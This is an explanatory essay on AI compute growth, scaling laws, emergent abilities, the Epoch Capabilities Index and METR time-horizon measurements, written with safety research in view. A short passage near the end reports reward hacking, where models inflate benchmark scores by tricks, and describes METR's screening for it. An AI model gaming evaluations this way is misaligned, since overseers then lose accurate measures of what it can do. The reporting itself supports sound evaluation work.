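Training runs may already have stopped getting longer. *AI in 2030* mentions reports that frontier training has settled at around two months. Developers could still stretch runs to 8.6 months, but that would be a one-time fourfold gain, worth about two years in the calculation.

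### Chips that the leading developers don't use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) together probably used less than half of the world's total. The rest probably went to smaller developers, to running models that anyone can download, and to other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose posts for social media feeds.

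Whether the five developers had less than half of the working AI computing power at the end of 2025 depends on how quickly buyers install their chips. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives median estimates for the five developers that add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If chips take three months to go into service, about 16 million were working at the end of 2025, and the five had 38% of them. If chips take six months, 12 million were working, and the five had 51%.

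For now, the leading AI companies can increase their computing power faster than the world's total grows by taking chips that others would have used. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Anthropic has agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its rival xAI.

This source of growth runs out as their share rises. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the total triples. They double their share in about two and a half years and hold roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow little faster than chip production. For it to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible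 only if AI has started to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise it expects compute to grow more slowly but not stop growing, because even flat spending adds chips every year.

Serving customers and training models already compete for the same chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand, so paying users faced usage limits and outages. By May, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year. Better efficiency relieves some of the shortage. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the underlying computing capacity grew only 2.6 times.

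### Power and building time

Power demand for frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 2.1 a year, according to *AI in 2030*. The largest runs used more than 100 megawatts when the paper was written. If the trend continues, they would need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than all but the largest power plants generate. Developers could spread a run over several sites, or generate power off the grid with gas or with solar panels and batteries.

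Data centre sites with power are scarce now. One set of data centres for Anthropic has five projects, each with 168 to 430 megawatts for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that using several developers is faster, partly because different companies control the few sites that already have permits and a large power connection.

In November 2026 the largest data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At the chip speed and 35% utilisation used above for DeepSeek-V3, a 90-day run there would use 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. That is close to the amount expected for that month if fivefold growth had continued since Grok 4. So the hardware for an on-trend run exists, whether or not anyone has used it for one.

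The same check shows a shortfall for January 2028. The largest site Epoch AI lists for that date is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, enough for 1 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 90 days, but the fivefold trend requires 2.8 × 10<sup>28</sup>. A developer could make up the difference by training for more than eight months or by combining sites, and 8-bit arithmetic would close part of the gap.

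A data centre that nobody has planned yet is unlikely to help by then, because a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that lead times grow with scale. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time and buying tens of thousands takes about six months, but building a new factory for advanced chips takes four to five years. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. If investors want to see a return before they pay for the next step, they will have to wait longer each time, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

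The size of this effect is uncertain. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, and a developer can apply for permits before it has the money. The slowdown also wasn't yet visible in OpenAI's budget for 2026, when the company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute, roughly three times as much as the year before.

### Money

Growth in chip supply depends on rising spending. Chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, so for sellers to supply 2.5 times as much computing power each year, buyers must spend about 1.7 times as much. If spending stopped growing and only the chips improved, the 4.3 years in the central calculation would fall to less than three.

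Capital spending (on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) at the largest buyers, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, has also been growing by a factor of about 1.7, or 70%, a year, while the cash from their operations has grown about 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 (The Decoder, *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*). Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 was about $730 billion in July, up from $485 billion in January (The Next Web, 2026). If that grew 70% a year until 2030, it would reach about $6 trillion, or roughly 5% of what the world economy produces today.

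The companies are borrowing, leasing equipment and selling shares to fill the gap, and so far investors have been willing to fund them. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt for it. Broadcom, a supplier, has promised to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion that lenders committed for chips. The other $4.5 billion has no such promise and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the $30 billion. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

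That is good evidence about the next year or two but weaker evidence about 2030. Other borrowers may not match Anthropic, whose revenue rose fivefold within months. Broadcom and Google, which backs the data-centre leases, also profit from the chips, so a fall in demand for AI could hurt them just as their guarantees came due. The Information presents the opposing view, that capital is already the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that each gigawatt costs up to $50 billion. At that price, the 10 gigawatts for a single training run in 2030 would cost $500 billion. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

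### Epoch AI and Toby Ord on the years to 2030

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects training compute to keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030, when the largest run would use about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. It argues that this trend, which has held since 2010, should be the default forecast unless there is a clear obstacle, and it finds none in chips, power or data. Companies' spending plans match the trend up to 2028. Epoch AI is least certain about investment after that, but thinks growing revenue could justify it.

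Epoch AI's own figures leave little room for such rapid growth in training compute beyond 2030. Epoch assumes that installed chip capacity grows 2.3 times a year. If the largest run starts at 2.5% of that capacity and its compute grows fourfold a year, it would use about 40% of the world's AI chips after five years. With fivefold growth, it would need about 120%, which is impossible unless runs get longer. The lower end of the forecast is therefore much easier to defend than the upper end.

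Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He was writing mainly about how much capability improves with extra compute, so he and Epoch AI could both be right.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two ways of using more compute in OpenAI's reasoning models. On a mathematics test, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the gain from reinforcement learning was about half as large, matching the gain from inference would take two successive 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

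Developers could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. In February 2026, Ord thought the compute used for reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and then tenfold again. At the estimated 2025 rate of tenfold every four months, both increases would take eight months. Most further gains would then have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

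Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord estimated his slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and that better training methods may have improved the returns since. It also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, so the expense of longer reasoning may not last. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* adds that better algorithms and chips would still multiply effective compute by ten every 1.6 years if AI's share of the economy stopped growing. These are good reasons to doubt the figure of 10,000 and to expect a milder slowdown. They are weaker objections to Ord's point that developers have nearly exhausted one cheap source of progress. Results from 2026 can't settle this, because he expected only a small slowdown that year.

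### What a slowdown would change

A slowdown would give safety researchers more time. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, a thousandfold increase would take 7.5 years instead of 4.3. The extra three years would help most with research that more staff can't speed up, and they would weaken the argument that the work must start immediately.

Models would keep their existing capabilities in a slowdown, and those capabilities would keep getting cheaper to use. Epoch AI gives the example of a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it. At the fastest rate in its range, the same task would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. It warns that the price decline may slow and that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be less robust. Even so, a dangerous capability that only a few rich organisations could afford at first might become affordable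 to many more people, even if the largest training runs stopped growing. Research on preventing misuse of existing models would remain urgent in that case.

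## Relating compute to capability

More compute matters to the case for safety research only if it makes models more capable. The best-tested link between compute and capability is the scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it is trained on.

### What ten times more compute buys

DeepMind's Chinchilla formula gives a language model's error, or loss, as *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>, where *N* is model size and *D* is the amount of training data. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The second and third terms shrink as compute grows, while *E* stays constant.

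A developer with ten times the compute does best to multiply both *N* and *D* by about 3.16, the square root of ten. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, the 2024 replication, α is about 0.35 and β about 0.37, so each of the last two terms shrinks to roughly two-thirds of its old value. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the replication's constants give

1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

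With ten times the compute, the sum becomes

1.817 + 0.055 + 0.049 = 1.921

Training has removed a third of the error it could remove, but total error has fallen by less than 3%. The typical probability (the geometric mean) the model gives to the right token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. Another tenfold increase in compute would remove about a third of the removable error that remains.

The curves relating loss to compute have held across more than seven orders of magnitude of scale, which makes them unusually reliable for a young field. But the loss is an average over every token, and predicting most tokens doesn't require any interesting ability. A fall of 0.05 in the loss could come from slightly better guesses everywhere or from learning to carry digits in a sum, and the curve doesn't show which.

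### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected published results and plotted them against training compute. On a test of simple arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then their scores jumped at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Scores for Google's LaMDA jumped at about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The technique of getting a model to write out its intermediate steps also helped only from about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP upwards.

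GPT-3's developers mistook a lack of scale for a possible design flaw on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. The developers suspected its design or training objective and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google then trained PaLM without the suggested changes, using about eight times GPT-3's compute, and it clearly beat chance.

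Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps appear "due to the researcher's choice of metric" (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). If a sum is marked right only when every digit is right, a model that gets most digits right scores the same as one that gets none. *Agentic Large Language Models* shows results that jump under a strict scoring rule and rise smoothly under a more lenient one.

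Suppose a task has ten steps, each step succeeds independently, and one mistake makes the whole task fail. The chance of success is then the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Nothing sudden happens in the left-hand column. In the right-hand one, a model looks useless until it gets about 80% of steps right, and then it improves very fast. Small tests exaggerate the effect. At 60% per step, a model that attempts 100 such tasks has a 55% chance of completing none of them, so a tester could easily record the ability as absent. (Real models sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, which the example ignores.)

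Wei and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They thought scoring rules were at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which don't require long answers. But multiple-choice scoring can also hide gradual improvement. A model can raise the probability of the right option from 10% to 30% and still get no credit if another option has 40%.

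*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes better evidence for real thresholds from Du and colleagues, who found that certain abilities appear once the pre-training loss falls below a particular level, even when the scoring rule is continuous. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, mentions more evidence of this kind. So the scoring probably produces some of the jumps but not all of them. A known loss threshold would help forecasters, because the scaling law predicts when a model will reach a given loss. But nobody knows the threshold for a new ability until some model has crossed it.

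Most of the concern about safety remains even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about every case. Someone who asks a model for a working program or a working cyberattack needs it to get every step right. If testers record only complete successes, they may see almost none for several generations of models and then a high success rate in the next. Testers can reduce the surprise by scoring partial progress on dangerous tasks. This works for attacks whose steps they already know, but helps much less with attacks nobody has thought of.

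### Benchmarks that fill up within about a year

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions. It saturates when the best scores are so high that it no longer separates good models from better ones. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Two recent benchmarks saturated at the fast end of that range, though both cases need a qualification.

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later. Between the two scores, Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 because 42% of all FrontierMath problems had errors, so part of the gain may come from the corrections.

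Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The best frontier model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026): 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. An advocate who says that scores went from about zero to about 100% in six months should add that the rise from 62.7% to 99.9% came with a different harness.

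### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Saturation makes long trends hard to measure, since no single test can rank both a 2023 model and a 2026 one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed a way to join many tests into one scale, and Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method assumes that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

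score = σ(α<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>)

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope (unrelated to the exponent in the scaling law) that describes how sharply the benchmark separates models. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 1, the predicted score is 73% when capability exceeds difficulty by one unit and 88% when it exceeds it by two.

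A computer then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. This is possible because the sets of tests that different models took overlap. If an old model and a new one have no test in common, a third model that shares tests with each can link them. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks. The equation doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit size, so Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model, and a model's index can shift slightly whenever new data are added.

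The single number predicts benchmark scores fairly well, explaining on average 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It works less well for specialised models. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models beat their predicted scores on a programming benchmark and fell short on one that used images. This matters for safety because a model with an unremarkable overall index could still be very good at something dangerous.

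Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The rate for models without extended reasoning was 6 points a year. Reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because the two rates cover different periods. The highest score for a non-reasoning model barely changed between March 2023, when GPT-4 scored 126.2, and February 2024, when the record was 126.5. It then rose 11 points over the next year, to 137.6 with GPT-4.5. The 6-point average therefore combines an almost flat year with one nearly as fast as the later trend. The flat year is uncertain, because the 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130.

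Ho and colleagues also date the acceleration to before the first reasoning models. Their best-fitting break was in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar acceleration, of 90%, in the same month. However, Ho and colleagues' detector falsely found an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in artificial data that had none. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up in several measures but warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

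### Separating the sources of progress

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and developers have also learned to get more from each operation. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues wrote a model's capability as

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is its training compute, *k* is the return to compute, and *b* is everything else, which they call algorithmic quality. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the models share a training recipe and differ in compute, so the slope of capability against compute isolates its effect. The average *k* was 0.168. With *k* fixed, they calculated *b* for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

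*e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> ≈ 6

Because *k* is in the exponent, small differences between families become very large ones.

| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

The full range runs from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the result from LLaMA 3.1 but had no strong reason to leave it out. They also assume that an algorithmic improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but lacked the data to test this. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues for a rate above this range, although one of its re-runs gives 44. High estimates may partly reflect models trained with little compute on the outputs of models trained with much more. Ho and colleagues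 removed such models from their data.

At the central values, fivefold growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units of capability a year, and better algorithms add 0.30. Compute therefore accounts for roughly half of the progress. Its share ranges from about a third with the lowest *k* in the table to nearly 60% with the highest. If training compute stopped growing, the central estimate implies that capability would still rise by about 7 ECI points a year, half the recent rate, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 12 points. That estimate may be too high, since developers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

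"Algorithms" is a loose label here, because *b* also includes the effects of better data and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* tried to measure the effect of reinforcement learning for o1, the reasoning counterpart of GPT-4o. It fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and used it to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1. The estimate was about nine times what GPT-4o had used, which is equivalent to about 16 months of scaling at fivefold growth a year.

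Extra inference compute gives a further gain. OpenAI's "Pro" versions use more of it on each answer, and in Epoch AI's data GPT-5.4 Pro scores 2 points above GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 3 points above GPT-5.5. Those gaps amount to two or three months of recent progress, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. The comparison understates the value of inference compute because the ordinary versions already reason at length. It also doesn't separate the effect of inference compute from that of reinforcement learning, which taught the models to use long reasoning.

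### Whether capability has units

Giving a yearly rate assumes that points on the scale are equal in size. Epoch AI claims that they are, at least in theory, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, denies that any existing measure of AI has this property. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but a pupil who gets six questions out of ten right isn't 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four. The test shows who is probably better, but not by how much.

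For the ECI, Lewis traces the problem to σ, which treats going from 50% to 73% as the same improvement as going from 73% to 88%. This is an assumption, and other curves fit too. If we define a new index, *U* = 2<sup>ECI/10</sup>, every model keeps its rank, but each gain of 10 ECI points doubles *U*, so the straight line becomes an exponential curve. The benchmark curves can be redrawn in terms of *U* and still predict exactly the same scores. Only the convention that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve favours the original index. Time horizons, the length of task a model can complete, similarly grow exponentially as the ECI rises in a straight line.

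Lewis also doubts that the 2024 acceleration was real. Many of the benchmarks released since then test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills that developers of reasoning models were training. In his analysis, the newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. Changes in the tests could therefore have bent the trend line even if the pace of AI progress stayed the same. He concedes that his evidence would look the same if the acceleration were real.

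Lizka (2026) made a related complaint six months earlier in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, but was less worried about measures in natural units, such as how much faster people do a job with AI help. Lewis accepts that hours and dollars are real units but thinks they measure something other than capability. For example, running speed can be measured exactly, but a footballer who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football.

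The best reply is that the case for safety research doesn't require a scale with equal units. It requires knowing whether models can do particular dangerous things and roughly when they will be able to, and stretching the axis doesn't change the date on which a model first completes a given attack. Forecasts can also be checked without settling the units. Ho and colleagues' trend of 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year. Starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, it implies a record of about 161 in June 2026, and Epoch AI's figure for Claude Fable 5, released that month, is 162.5. Redrawing both the scale and the trend line in terms of *U* would give the same forecast, so its success depends on the benchmarks but not on the choice of units. Even a good forecast of test scores falls short of a forecast of harm.

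Lewis's argument is a stronger objection to slogans such as "AI is improving exponentially" and "AI is slowing down." Both can describe the same results on different scales, so anyone who uses either should name the measure. He advises arguing about specific questions in their own terms. For cyber risk, that would mean looking at incidents, insurance premiums and tests of what models can break into. A funder choosing between safety projects would learn more from those than from a further ten-point rise in the ECI.

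## Reading measurements of the length of task AI can do

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, rates AI models by the length of task they can finish, because hours are easier to picture than points on a capability index. The length of a task is the time it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits METR's chart of these horizons with helping to build support for a slowdown in AI development.

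A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long a model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

### How METR calculates a horizon

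METR starts with tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one attempt succeeds in one hour and another in four, the human time is two hours.

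METR then connects the model to software that lets it use tools, adjusts the set-up on a separate set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on every test task. The next step is to fit a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success, *p*, from the human time, *t*:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub> *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable model, and β is the amount by which the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. (Neither is related to the exponents in the scaling law.) At 50% success the odds are even and the left side is zero. At 80% the odds are four to one and it is ln 4. Solving for *t* gives the two horizons that METR publishes:

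*t*<sub>50</sub> = 2<sup>α/β</sup>

*t*<sub>80</sub> = 2<sup>(α − ln 4)/β</sup>

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The success curves don't use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the method doesn't build exponential growth into the result.

### A flat curve and a 50% bar

METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures determine the whole curve. The longer horizon is 10.7 times the shorter, or 3.4 doublings, so β is ln 4 divided by 3.4, about 0.41. Each doubling in task length therefore cuts the odds of success by only a third.

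| Chance of success | Task length for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 95% | about 2 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 20% | about 52 hours |

On such a flat curve, a small gain in success rate produces a large gain in the horizon. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded on 60% of five-hour tasks instead of 50%, with the same slope, its 50% horizon would have doubled. The flatness of the curve is also why the intervals around METR's estimates are so wide.

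*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler model, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. The 80% horizon would then be about 32% of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The measured 80% horizon is only 27 minutes, which suggests that something besides length makes tasks hard.

METR's results for GPT-5 also suggest that a 50% success rate mostly reflects which tasks a model can do. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Letting the model try again therefore helps only on the tasks with mixed results.

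Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success threshold doesn't measure reliable performance, and he considers unreliability the main weakness of this kind of AI. He is right that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can dependably do 16-hour tasks. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The curve for Opus 4.5 puts its 99% horizon at about seven seconds, which shows how poorly the formula estimates horizons so far from the middle of the data.

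The required success rate depends on the use. A bank that lets an agent move money without supervision needs a rate much closer to 99%, whereas a criminal who can tell when an attack has worked may be satisfied with 20%.

### The trend and the tasks behind it

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024, and estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. They wrote that if the results carried over to real software work, on this trend AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

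In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 models, including these five:

| Model | Original 50% horizon | Time Horizon 1.1 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
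| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that March, so these values are no longer current, but they show how much the choice of tasks matters. Estimates for older models fell and estimates for newer ones rose. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although both estimates used mostly the same models. Over three years, the old rate multiplies the horizon by about 100 and the new one by about 330. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and therefore have a slightly different trend.

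As with training compute, the doubling time depends on the starting date. With the new tasks, it is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. An advocate who says "every three months" is using the 89-day figure, which is based on the fewest models.

Small groups of tasks can have a large effect on a model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range because there were only six, most of them from hacking contests. The post argues that a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests.

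Human completion times are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of tasks in the whole suite have no valid measured time. If experts' estimates for long tasks are double the true length, the newest models' time horizons will be too long, GPT-4's will be unchanged, and the trend will look steeper than it is.

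Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, came close to the limit of what METR's task suite can measure. Journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's estimate as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, a difference equal to about 16 months of progress at a doubling every 131 days. METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at around 16 hours and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

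Reward hacking, or scoring well by a trick, can also inflate a horizon. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, then several people review those runs and correct the scores. Reviewers may still miss some tricks, and because there are so few long tasks, a handful of missed tricks could lengthen a horizon noticeably.

Nguyen and Fithian themselves object to the scale. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human, and found almost no rise between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Many 80% horizons fall in or near this range, including the 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, and a slight improvement there can lengthen the horizon a lot. Outside the range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with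 each doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth itself.

### Work that a computer cannot score

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results show almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He says the tasks are contrived and the people METR timed are a small, biased sample of its peers. The complaint about the sample is the weaker objection to the trend, because if METR's testers are all unusually fast or slow, every horizon shifts by a similar factor and the doubling time barely changes.

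The complaint about the tasks is harder to answer, and METR largely accepts it. Because the tasks are scored by computer, they exclude work that depends on judging what is worth doing. They also involve no other people or AI agents, rarely limit resources, and seldom penalize a single mistake. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. However, it found similar exponential trends in several other fields, although the horizons differed greatly.

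METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, after adding far longer tasks and more open-ended work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on work that needed judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

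Even so, models were getting better at designing tests. METR described Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models as "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design could presumably be good enough to pass and METR could still have no use for it. Two verbal grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

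METR's tests of judgement are also small. METR (2026) had ten working days to examine Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September, and used five tasks. One was a set of rated conceptual arguments, and another was a contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic could review and edit METR's first draft of the summary, though METR approved the final text.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

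AI companies can measure agents' success on work that their own staff assign. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, success rose from 13% to 35%.

These averages combine very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also gives OpenAI's figures of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments used to train and test models.

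The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses the companies' data to argue that METR's chart badly misrepresents real work. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because ambiguous or impossible tasks, or faulty tools, may have caused some failures. The METR horizons he would expect from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

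Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, much like freelancers in their first week, whereas a company's estimates probably reflect staff who know the code. Naam accepts that an expert could be up to ten times faster. If experts are ten times faster, the gaps shrink to 3.3 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google.

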